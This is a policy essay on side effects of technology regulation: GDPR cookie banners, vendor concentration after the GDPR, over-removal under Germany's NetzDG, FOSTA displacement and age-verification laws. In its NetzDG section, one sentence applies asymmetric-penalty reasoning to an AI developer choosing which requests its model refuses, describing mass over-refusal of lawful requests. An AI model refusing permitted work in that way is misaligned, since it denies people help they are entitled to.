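Cookie-consent law is meant to let people decide who tracks them, and it treats a recorded yes as evidence that they have decided. But the party that wants the yes designs the form, and it can get one from a person who is hurried, annoyed or mistaken about the alternatives. This is paper compliance, which means satisfying what a regulator checks without achieving the rule's purpose. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes manipulative banners mainly to this conflict of interest and predicts that new tricks will replace any that regulators ban.

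Apple's iPhone offers a rough check on whether it matters who designs the consent form. Apps must use a prompt designed by Apple to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple has much less to gain from a yes than the app does, and the prompt's wording discourages sharing. Farronato and colleagues cite a consent rate of around 44%, well below the 61% to 65% on their own plain banner. The prompt probably explains only part of the gap, since phone data may be more sensitive than browsing data, but consent is lower on the prompt that discourages sharing, as one would expect.

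### Was the law sound and the enforcement weak?

Most banners didn't comply with the law even on paper, so paper compliance can't be the whole explanation. Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 British sites that used one of the five most popular consent platforms against three minimal conditions: visitors consented by a clear action, rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes, which the GDPR specifically rules out. News sites may have been worse. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes an inspection of 300 news sites, 297 of which used manipulative designs.

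This looks like a failure of enforcement. Suppose a website has a million visitors a month and earns an extra cent from each one it can track (these numbers are invented). If hiding the reject button raises consent by 8 percentage points, as it did on Farronato and colleagues' assigned websites, the site gains 80,000 consenting visitors and €800 a month, or €9,600 a year. If the chance of a fine in any year is one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed €9.6 million for hiding the button to lose money on average. A site of this size would almost never face a fine that large. Bruegel notes that many of the national authorities responsible are chronically short of resources.

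Regulators have changed banners when they concentrated on one company. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million for making people click further to find the option to refuse, which *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites as an example of unlawful design. Google added a "reject all" button to its European banner in 2022. But the fine seems to have had little effect on the wider market. Bruegel cites a 2025 study that found fewer than 15% of the top 10,000 European websites had fully compliant banners. The British figure from 2019 covers different sites, so we can't compare the two closely, but together they show no sign of a large improvement.

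The American experiment suggests that if every site had an equal reject button, refusals in ordinary browsing would rise from about 5% of banners to 14%. The best evidence would be a count of refusals before and after a regulator's order. The experiment is a weaker substitute because its participants were used to seeing fewer banners than Europeans. Nearly tripling refusals would be a real success for enforcement, but people would still face the question on every site, many would still close the banner without answering, and a refusal would protect them only if the site honoured it. On that last problem, EDRi argues that regulators who concentrate on the wording and design of banners miss the tracking behind them.

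Regulators could enforce the law better without inspecting every website. In 2019 the five platforms that Nouwens and colleagues studied supplied well over half of the consent banners on popular British sites. About a quarter of the sites using QuantCast, one of the five, met the minimal conditions, but none of the 83 using Crownpeak did. Regulators could have corrected thousands of sites at once by forcing the platforms to remove unlawful settings, roughly as Nouwens and colleagues recommended.

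Weak enforcement therefore explains much of the difficulty in refusing. But even if every banner were lawful, people would still lose time to them, and some would still agree without thinking.

### Did people end up with less control?

The law probably did not backfire for most people. Without it, websites could have tracked anyone who had not blocked cookies, and few would have had a reason to let people refuse. Research that Nouwens and colleagues summarise found some decline in tracking after the GDPR, mostly on private-sector sites, although 90% of 2,000 busy websites still used cookies that could identify individuals. The law made a little progress toward its goal, and the minutes people lose to banners are a side effect.

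People who delete their cookies are an exception. A site usually stores a refusal in a cookie, so anyone who clears them is asked again on the next visit. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, argue that this has lowered protection, because deleting cookies after each session used to be an easy way to limit tracking. The law may well have backfired for people who gave up this habit to avoid the banners.

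### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission has been trying to reduce the number of banners for years. In 2017 it proposed a regulation that would have let people set their preferences in the browser, but governments, companies and privacy groups could not agree, and the Commission moved to drop it in February 2025. It tried again on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. (A companion omnibus postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act. It has been in force since July 2026 and is a separate law.)

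The package would add two articles on cookies to the GDPR. Article 88a would list purposes that need no consent, such as security and counting a site's own visitors. For all other purposes, sites would have to let people refuse with a single click and, after a refusal, wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Article 88b would let people answer once in the browser, which would then send their choice to each website. Websites would have to respect this signal after two years, and the makers of all but the smallest browsers would have four years to build it. News and other media companies could ignore the signal and keep asking.

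This would stop websites from designing the consent question themselves, which is why supporters think it could succeed where banners failed. But Bruegel points out that many browser makers also profit from personal data and could design the browser setting to make refusing confusing too. The European Tech Alliance, an industry group, fears that a few intermediaries would become new gatekeepers between websites and their users, according to Markeviciute's *The EU’s plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'*. Polish diplomats similarly warned that the largest technology companies could gain an advantage.

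Google lobbied against the plan, although it makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and might be expected to support the plan if the gatekeeper argument were right. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) reports that Google told governments browser-level consent would make advertising revenue collapse. Google's opposition weakens the gatekeeper argument but doesn't refute it, because Google could lose revenue overall and still gain power over smaller rivals.

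Kollnig, who studies technology law at Maastricht University, replies that California has for years required companies to respect a browser signal called Global Privacy Control, and that online advertising there has not collapsed. This is encouraging, but California's signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, which companies may continue unless a person turns the signal on. In Europe tracking requires consent, so a browser that asked everyone plainly might lead to many more refusals. European media associations expect this. Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus* quotes them calling both articles "disproportionate and unworkable".

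Privacy groups disagree. EDRi supports binding browser signals but wants them in the ePrivacy Directive, which protects all information on a device, personal or not. It worries that companies would stretch exemptions for security and audience measurement to cover ordinary tracking, and it objects to letting media companies ignore a refusal. It also notes that the six-month rule limits how often a site can ask again after a user refuses, while consent could last indefinitely. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, still urged governments to keep Article 88b, calling it one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers in September 2026 to adopt the Commission's cookie proposal.

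In June 2026, EU governments' draft dropped Article 88b but kept 88a. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the position they agreed on 21 October removed both. That position lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading. It makes a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and it places no duty on browsers.

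The governments' version would probably spare people many banners, so it is a reasonable way to save them time. But it would give them little control over tracking, because sites that still need consent would go on designing the question and would still benefit when people agree.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the governments only after that (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

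## Did the GDPR strengthen the largest technology firms?

The GDPR gave websites a reason to reconsider which companies they work with. Critics say websites responded by dropping small suppliers and keeping Google and Facebook, which together already took 56% of global digital advertising spending.

### What the law asks of websites and their vendors

Websites buy many services from outside companies, known as vendors. A newspaper might use one vendor to sell its advertising space, another to count its readers and a third to host its videos. When a reader opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers directly, which gives the vendor the browser's internet address and often lets it set a cookie. The GDPR treats both the address and the cookie's identifier as personal data.

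The GDPR requires companies to process no more personal data than they need, a principle known as data minimisation. They must also protect the data, report breaches, and let people see, correct or erase their own records. Websites have extra duties because they choose their outside vendors. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) explains that a website must tell visitors about any transfer of their data to vendors and make sure that those vendors follow the law. It can also share responsibility for a vendor's violations. In 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that a website with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data processing steps that the two had determined together.

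Before the GDPR, the maximum fine for a privacy violation was typically between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. This made every vendor on a page a larger legal risk to the website, and a site could reduce that risk by removing some of them.

### Fewer vendors, and a larger share for the biggest

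Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured which vendors websites removed. Their software opened the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing to websites as a visitor from France, and recorded every vendor the browser contacted. The first scan was in the two days before the GDPR became enforceable on 25 May. A week after that date, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of 15%. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated over the same period.

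The second figure comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 of the 100 contracts in a market. The index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. If the smallest vendor's customers all drop it and hire nobody else, the other two still have 50 and 30 contracts, but out of 80. Their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the index rises by about 40% to about 5,310, although neither firm gained a customer and total use fell by a fifth. If all three vendors had lost a fifth of their contracts, the index would have stayed at 3,800.

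Johnson and colleagues counted each connection between a website and a vendor as one contract. These are their results for all vendors and for the four largest categories:

| Type of vendor | Change in vendors per site after one week | Index before | Index after one week | Change in index by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24% | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
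| Hosting | −10% | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | −12% | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |

The 17% rise in the first row is less alarming than it sounds, since an index of 171 is very low. It is low partly because the calculation treats advertising exchanges and font libraries as competitors, so the separate categories are more informative. Under the guidelines Johnson and colleagues used, American regulators consider a market above 2,500 highly concentrated and scrutinize mergers that add 100 points. Audience measurement and social media were already well above 2,500, and each gained more than 100 points in a week.

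Advertising looks competitive in the table mainly because websites use several advertising vendors at once. Google's advertising platform appeared on 62.8% of sites but accounted for only 14.5% of connections in its category. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) found an index six times higher for web trackers when it took account of each tracker's prominence and grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies. Because the level depends so heavily on the choice of measure, the change over time is more trustworthy. Johnson and colleagues found broadly the same change with two other definitions of market share.

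Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Google's share of all connections rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among the remaining vendors, the index fell by 6%. Johnson and colleagues also looked at sites that had used both the leading vendor in a category and a competitor, and then dropped one. These sites kept Google 98.9% of the time in advertising and Facebook 87.2% of the time in social media.

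Both companies still lost customers. Google's advertising platform was on 57.2% of sites, down from 62.8%, and Facebook was on 45.0%, down from 49.8%. As in the invented example, the leaders had a larger share of a smaller market.

### Did the change last?

By December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before the GDPR, and overall concentration had also returned to its earlier level. Advertising was the main exception. Sites still used 6.3% fewer advertising vendors than in May, and concentration in that category was, coincidentally, still 6.3% higher. The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, notes that regulators had scrutinised advertising vendors the most.

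Weak enforcement is a plausible reason for the rebound. Regulators criticised the industry's practices but fined nobody in it until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked resources. In the 2020 version of the paper by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, sites in the countries with the laxest regulators had returned to their old number of vendors by July 2018, while sites in the strictest countries took until the end of the year. Only a third of the broken connections resumed. Sites mostly signed up with established vendors that were new to them, rather than restoring vendors they had removed in a panic.

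Johnson and colleagues then checked two later occasions when websites had reason to expect stricter enforcement: a revision of the industry's consent standard in autumn 2020, and a deadline set by the French regulator in spring 2021. Both times, vendor use fell and concentration rose. These results are some of the best evidence in the study because they make it much less likely that the drop in May 2018 was a coincidence.

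Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a longer-lasting effect. Google gained market share, while every other vendor either lost share or stayed where it was. Websites' use of third-party cookies, which vendors set, also fell and stayed lower.

The two studies differ on how long the effect lasted partly because Peukert and colleagues had a year of data from before the GDPR, so they could account for the earlier growth in vendor use of about 6% a year. If that growth had continued without the law, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December 2018, instead of the 14.6 that Johnson and colleagues observed.

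This explains only some of the difference, since the shortfall of 0.4 vendors is small compared with the initial drop of about two. The studies also looked at different visitors. Peukert and colleagues used data collected from the United States, so they observed the GDPR's effect on people it did not protect. If anything, that should have made the effect shorter-lived. Johnson and colleagues found that after three months, American visitors to mostly European sites encountered about as many vendors as Europeans had before the law. The focus on cookies cannot fully explain the difference either, because in Johnson and colleagues' data the vendors that used third-party cookies rebounded much like the rest.

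It is therefore fairly certain that Google's share rose when the GDPR took effect, but it is unclear how much of the gain lasted. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* goes too far in concluding from the 17% figure that small firms are at a growing disadvantage. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) more carefully concludes that the law left the tracking industry's overall structure largely unaffected and may have made the industry more concentrated.

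### Apps that disappeared and apps that nobody made

The largest estimates of harm concern mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The paper attributes both changes to the law.

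Few people used the apps that disappeared, which together had about 3.3% of the market. The new apps that were never released could matter much more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can't predict success well, since higher costs would otherwise have discouraged only the failures. The law therefore prevented popular apps as well as useless ones. They estimate that users will eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, which is the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them.

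Kollnig and Binns, in a critique published by the University of Oxford (2022), argue that Google itself removed most of the apps that disappeared from the Play Store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, then carried out the first large-scale removal of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's App Store had no comparable drop. Apple charges developers a yearly fee and had always removed outdated apps, so it had no backlog.

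Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but thought the relevant changes came too early or too late to explain the drop. They note that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps, and that the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. The GDPR could explain both patterns, but the clear-out could explain them equally well, because Google was removing outdated apps and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy.

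A comparison between countries doesn't support the GDPR explanation either. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected the whole world, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. But a worldwide clear-out by Google would have produced the same numbers, so the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps is weak.

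The evidence on new apps is better, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies can't have been responsible. But the decline on both stores began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the app business may have been slowing down anyway. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly deterred some apps, but it probably didn't cause the whole decline.

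### Investment in new companies

Johnson and colleagues also cite work by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who found that venture capital investment in EU technology firms fell after the GDPR, and that the effect varied with how strict the national regulator was. If fewer start-ups get funding now, Google could have fewer competitors in ten years. But this is indirect evidence about the largest firms, because most start-ups never compete with them. Some of the money may have gone to American start-ups instead, in which case a comparison with the United States would overstate the damage to Europe.

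The GDPR also created business for some new companies. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) counted fewer than 20 suppliers of consent banners before the law and 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market among the European sites studied, but newcomers such as Cookiebot quickly reduced its share. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues measured a 56.5% rise in concentration among vendors of privacy tools by December 2018, but their list of these vendors dates from before the GDPR and leaves out the newcomers.

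### Why would a privacy law help large firms?

One possible cause is fixed compliance costs, which are about the same for small and large firms. If legal advice and record-keeping cost €50,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with €500,000 in revenue, but only 0.005% for one with €1 billion. In practice, large companies spend more. Peukert and colleagues cite industry estimates of $1.1 billion for 350 large British companies and $7.8 billion for 500 large American ones, or about $3 million and $16 million each. Compliance costs therefore put small firms at a disadvantage only to the extent that some of those costs don't decrease with firm size.

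Fixed costs probably deterred some app developers. In the German survey, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs, and some mentioned paying for lawyers and data protection officers. But such costs explain little of what happened to website vendors. If small vendors had been unable to afford compliance, many would have left the market, but hardly any did. The largest vendor to disappear completely from mostly European sites had been on only 101 of them.

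The second possible cause is that websites preferred suppliers they already knew and valued. Suppose a site expects each supplier to cost it €500 a year in legal risk. Google's advertising service earns the site €20,000 a year, and a small advertising exchange earns it €300. The site will keep Google and drop the exchange, even if it considers them equally risky. It has another reason to do so if it trusts Google more to follow the law.

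The data on vendors support this explanation best. Sites made the cuts themselves and nearly always kept the leading vendor. Concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to use personal data, and by only 5.6% among the others, as one would expect if legal risk prompted the cuts. It is harder to tell whether sites thought the large vendors were safer or just more useful. In 2018, Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's standard for passing on users' consent choices, so sites had to send each a separate signal. Sites kept them despite the extra work, which suggests usefulness mattered a lot.

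Sites with a small share of European visitors removed about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, not just European revenue. If two companies each earn €1 billion, but one makes €50 million of it in Europe and the other €950 million, both could be fined €40 million. The first would be risking that fine for far less European business. The threat of fines therefore seems to have had the most effect on the sites that handled the least European data.

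A third theory is that large firms obtain consent more easily because people recognise their names or already use their services. Johnson and colleagues compared sites with and without consent tools and found that concentration rose by similar amounts, 19.8% and 16.5% respectively. Hardly any consent banners named vendors on the first screen in 2018, so visitors had little opportunity to favour familiar names. This is good evidence against the theory for website vendors, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Google and Facebook when they ask users directly on their own services.

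### A side effect or a backfire?

The GDPR's defenders can reply that websites were supposed to share less data. On this view, if a site sends its visitors' data to 12 companies instead of 14, the law has worked. It was not meant to protect the two companies that lost a customer, so higher concentration is a side effect. The GDPR's preamble does say that differences between national privacy laws can distort competition, but that is an argument for having the same rules in every EU country, not for reducing Google's size.

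Johnson similarly told AdExchanger that the research is not an argument against privacy laws, and that lawmakers need "a full accounting" of their effects (*Privacy regs like GDPR hurt competition in the short term, study finds*).

Concentration could still defeat the law's purpose if it let one company see more of what people do online. That doesn't seem to have happened in the first weeks, because Google's advertising and measurement services were on fewer sites than before. A more serious objection is that the privacy gain was small and, outside advertising, mostly gone by December. For website vendors, the GDPR did not backfire, but it achieved less than its supporters hoped and temporarily helped Google against its competitors.

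Apps are a harder case, because app users are among the people the GDPR was meant to protect. They gained some privacy. The share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that decline had begun earlier, and *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in the distribution of third-party tracking across apps on the British Play Store. If users also lost a third of the value they get from apps, as estimated, most would be worse off and the law would have backfired. The true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the entire fall in new apps and that the missing apps would have been as good as the rest. The fall began before the law took effect, and the missing apps would have been somewhat less likely to become popular. Nobody has measured the loss well enough to say whether it outweighs the gain in privacy.

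## Do content-removal laws remove too much or push harm elsewhere?

The threat of GDPR fines led websites to drop small suppliers that earned them little. When Germany threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million for leaving illegal posts online, critics expected the networks to respond similarly by removing posts whose legality was unclear.

Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, in 2017, after more than a million refugees had arrived in the country and hate speech against them had spread on social media. The law covered only existing speech offences, such as incitement to hatred and defamation. It required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually gave them a week to decide on other reported posts. Penalties took effect on 1 January 2018.

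Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, justified the NetzDG with a test in which a youth-protection organisation reported about 200 posts to each of three networks. YouTube removed 90% of the posts reported to it, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1% (Echikson and Knodt, 2018, *Germany's NetzDG*).

Free-speech groups, journalists' organisations and the technology industry objected that the law punished networks for keeping illegal posts but not for deleting lawful ones. On the day penalties took effect, Twitter blocked a post about Muslim men by Beatrix von Storch, a politician from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Twitter later suspended the account of a satirical magazine that had mocked her post. Critics saw this as the start of the removal of lawful posts they had predicted.

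### When does a network delete a post?

The critics were describing an asymmetric penalty, which punishes one kind of mistake heavily and the opposite mistake lightly or not at all. Suppose that wrongly keeping an illegal post costs a network 50, and wrongly deleting a lawful one costs it 1, perhaps because an annoyed user posts less. Let *p* be the probability, in the moderator's judgment, that a post is illegal. Keeping the post costs 50*p* on average, and deleting it costs 1 − *p*. The network deletes the post when

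50*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose users report 1,000 posts, each with a 5% chance of being illegal, so about 50 are illegal and 950 are lawful. Keeping them all would cost the network 2,500 (50 illegal posts at 50 each), while deleting them all would cost 950 (950 lawful posts at 1 each). The network therefore deletes them all, removing 19 lawful posts for every illegal one. The same reasoning applies to any company that is penalized for only one kind of mistake, including an AI developer deciding which requests its model should refuse.

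The result depends on the ratio between the cost of wrongly keeping a post and the cost of wrongly deleting one. NetzDG made that ratio much less extreme than the maximum fine suggests. The authorities could fine a network only for "systematic" failures, so an honest mistake about a single post carried no penalty. If one mistake in 50 counted toward a fine, the average cost of wrongly keeping a post would fall from 50 times the cost of wrongly deleting one to the same amount. The network would then delete only posts that were more likely than not to be illegal.

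Users also sued Facebook to get deleted posts back. In August 2018, a Munich appeals court ruled that the company could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, but a Dresden court ruled the same month that it could delete lawful hate speech under its own rules. Fines were rare, and only one had become legally effective by September 2021, according to Andres and Slivko's *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021). Facebook paid €5 million for errors in a compliance report, not for leaving posts up.

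### What the networks reported

NetzDG required networks to publish figures on complaints every six months. These are the results for the first half of 2018, from Echikson and Knodt and from Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*:

| Network | Items reported under NetzDG | Share removed | Staff handling these complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21.2% | about 65 |
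| YouTube | 214,827 | 27.1% | about 100 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 10.8% | more than 50 |

The extreme version of the prediction was wrong. A network following the 2% rule would keep a post only if it was almost certain the post was lawful. Twitter kept nine in ten of the posts reported to it, so it would have needed to be that confident about all of them. This is unlikely, even if some users report whatever they dislike, because the form made them choose which section of the criminal code they thought the post had broken. Facebook also consulted outside lawyers 54 times, which would have been a waste of money if it deleted everything doubtful.

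The networks may still have deleted many lawful posts. If only 5% of the posts reported to Twitter were illegal, then at least half of those it removed were lawful. Outsiders could not check, because the reports gave only totals, not the posts. Andres and Slivko note that the German government's own evaluation in 2020 also lacked the data needed to assess the quality of the decisions.

Facebook's figures are the least informative. YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for reporting posts. Facebook put its form behind a separate link, next to the company's legal information, and warned users that false statements could be punishable. It received 886 complaints, covering the 1,704 items in the table, although it had more users than YouTube or Twitter. Heldt doubts that Facebook's procedure was as easy to recognise as the law required.

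Facebook also checked every reported post against its own community standards first. If a post broke them, Facebook deleted it worldwide and, according to Echikson and Knodt, left it out of the NetzDG figures. In those six months, it blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred and removed about six million worldwide under its own hate-speech rules. Most of its moderation therefore stayed outside the process that could lead to a fine. Facebook published the report the law required, but nobody could use it to tell whether the company was deleting too much or too little.

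Heldt found that YouTube and Twitter also applied their own rules first. Any excessive deletion could have happened under those rules, and the NetzDG figures would not include it.

### Were the deleted comments lawful?

The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France, and Sweden. Its director describes the results in Mchangama (2024), *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. The highest share was on Facebook in Germany, and the share on German YouTube channels was 98.9%. More than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate.

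This is strong evidence that many lawful comments get deleted, but much weaker evidence that NetzDG is responsible. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Some deletions may therefore be editorial choices, such as a newspaper clearing insults from its own Facebook page. Mchangama points out that Meta found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024 before any user reported it. But NetzDG required networks to act on complaints, so deletions that no complaint prompted are more likely to come from Meta's own rules.

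The comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. At least 87.5% of deleted comments were lawful in every country, though neither France nor Sweden had a law with as much influence on moderation as NetzDG. Most deleted comments in Germany would probably have been lawful without it. Measuring NetzDG's effect would require the number of lawful comments platforms deleted before and after 2018, which can't be worked out from the lawful share of a later sample.

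### Less hate online and fewer attacks

The best evidence on whether NetzDG achieved its goal comes from two studies of what people posted. Andres and Slivko compared the AfD's German Twitter followers with those of the Freedom Party, a similar party in Austria, where the law did not apply. They scored tweets with Perspective, Google software that estimates how hateful or insulting a text is, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the law's effect.

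In Germany, the number of original hateful tweets about migration and religion fell by 10% relative to Austria, or about one fewer per user every two months. The average intensity of hate fell by about 2 percentage points. Tweets on other subjects did not change, which suggests the law reduced the hateful tweets it targeted without making these users more cautious in general. The effects are modest, but each hateful tweet in the sample had been retweeted four times on average, so the drop in original tweets also meant fewer retweets. Andres and Slivko also found signs that users outside Germany became less hateful. If some of those users were in the comparison group, the true effect was larger than estimated.

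*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses tweets containing the word "refugee" to compare users in Germany who had been hateful before the country's content-removal law with users who had not. Toxicity, Perspective's measure of offensive or disrespectful language, fell by 19% among the quarter of users who had been the most toxic and by about 5% among AfD followers. The 5% is the safer figure because people picked for an extreme record tend to look milder later even if nothing has changed. Twitter's data included only tweets that had not been deleted, so the fall combines deletions with changes in what people wrote.

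The study found little sign that users felt silenced. Toxic users wrote less about rape, terrorism and Nazi comparisons, but discussion of censorship did not increase. The platforms covered by the law also gained 8.1% more unique users, compared with similar platforms outside the law and with the same platforms in other countries. Some people probably prefer a network with less abuse.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues then tested whether the law reduced attacks on refugees. They reasoned that if online hate contributed to violence, attacks should have fallen most in towns where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. Anti-refugee incidents fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation more AfD followers per resident (a typical gap between a town and the average). The effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and attitudes toward refugees did not improve,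 so the law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to organise.

The 1% figure compares towns with each other, so it does not give the total effect for Germany. To estimate that, the researchers compared Germany with a synthetic control, a blend of 21 other countries, and found that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year. This estimate is less certain because it depends on how well the blend represents a Germany without the law. But it held up in placebo tests that repeated the analysis on other countries and on homicides, where NetzDG should have had no effect.

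NetzDG therefore achieved its own goal. Any loss of lawful speech is a side effect. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say that a full assessment of the law would have to include this loss, but that it is harder to measure with data like theirs. Someone who thinks the loss was large could still oppose the law, but they would need better evidence than the removal rates or the count of deleted comments.

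Some extremists may have left for services the law did not cover, such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Andres and Slivko's theory predicts this, and a rise in total users could conceal it. But attacks fell, which would not have happened if the people who organised them had moved and carried on.

### FOSTA and the move overseas

Displacement happens when users or suppliers move a regulated activity somewhere the rule does not reach. This usually makes a law less effective, but the law backfires only if the activity becomes harmful enough in its new place to raise total harm. Suppose a law restricts a website with 100 users who each do the same amount of harm, and 60 move to another site while 40 stop. Total harm rises only if those who moved do, on average, more than 1.67 times as much harm as before (100 ÷ 60).

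The American market for commercial sex had already moved once without any new law. The classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers went to Backpage, also a single American site, which became the market leader.

After authorities seized Backpage and the anti-trafficking law FOSTA came into force in April 2018, the online market for paid sex moved to places that were harder to police. GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that many operators moved their servers, web hosting and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. American investigators had to ask foreign governments for evidence, which can take months or years. Buyers also turned to "hobby boards", where they review people who sell sex, and to "sugar dating" sites, which present paid sex as a relationship. Sellers increasingly used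 ordinary social media and dating apps, some of which encrypt messages or delete them automatically.

If these changes made trafficking victims harder to find, the harm per user may well have risen enough for a backfire. But FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage came too close together for GAO to separate their effects. Closing Backpage forced its users to move elsewhere, as closing Craigslist's adult section had. The seizure and FOSTA each gave operators good reason to go abroad, since the seizure showed that prosecutors would act under older laws and FOSTA gave them a new one.

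Prosecutors made little use of FOSTA. Most of the 11 cases they brought against such platforms from 2014 to 2020 relied on racketeering and money-laundering laws. GAO counted a single FOSTA prosecution, against the owner of cityxguide.com, and it covered only the law's aggravated offence. Prosecutors had charged another operator with the basic offence in 2019, but the judge acquitted him. The law might still have frightened operators into leaving, but few can have left because they saw prosecutors win cases under it.

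### Age checks on pornography sites

American age-verification laws provide a cleaner test of displacement, because states adopted them at different times and many had not adopted them. As of January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, and 16 explicitly called for government-issued identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The two largest pornography sites responded differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana, the first state to require it, and blocked visitors in nearly all the other states with these laws. XVideos ignored the laws. It is based in the Czech Republic, where American states would have had trouble collecting a fine.

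Lang and colleagues published their hypotheses before running the main analysis, and found that searches for Pornhub fell by 51% while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, rose by 23.6%. The results changed little across 3,200 versions of the analysis. Texas provided a useful check because litigation delayed its law, which was due to take effect in September 2023. Searches for Pornhub fell there only after the courts let the law proceed and the site left the state.

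The two main percentages would nearly cancel out only if both sites had about the same number of searches before the law, because each is relative to searches for that site alone. If Pornhub had 1,000 searches and XVideos had 500, Pornhub would lose 510 and XVideos would gain only about 240, so the total would fall by 18%. Google's figures don't give the absolute numbers. The published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), concludes that overall consumption probably fell. VPNs make this harder to judge, because they can hide where a search comes from.

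Some adults presumably stopped using Pornhub because they did not want to upload identification, but better privacy might not have kept them. Louisiana's system confirmed to the site only that a visitor was over 18, yet searches there fell much as they did in states that Pornhub had left.

For children, displacement probably made the laws less useful without making them backfire. Neither site had been checking ages before. A child who switched to XVideos gained no protection, but was worse off only if XVideos had worse material or more of it. Children who gave up after meeting an age check were better off by the laws' own standard. The search data can't show how many children did either.

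### Australia's ban for under-16s

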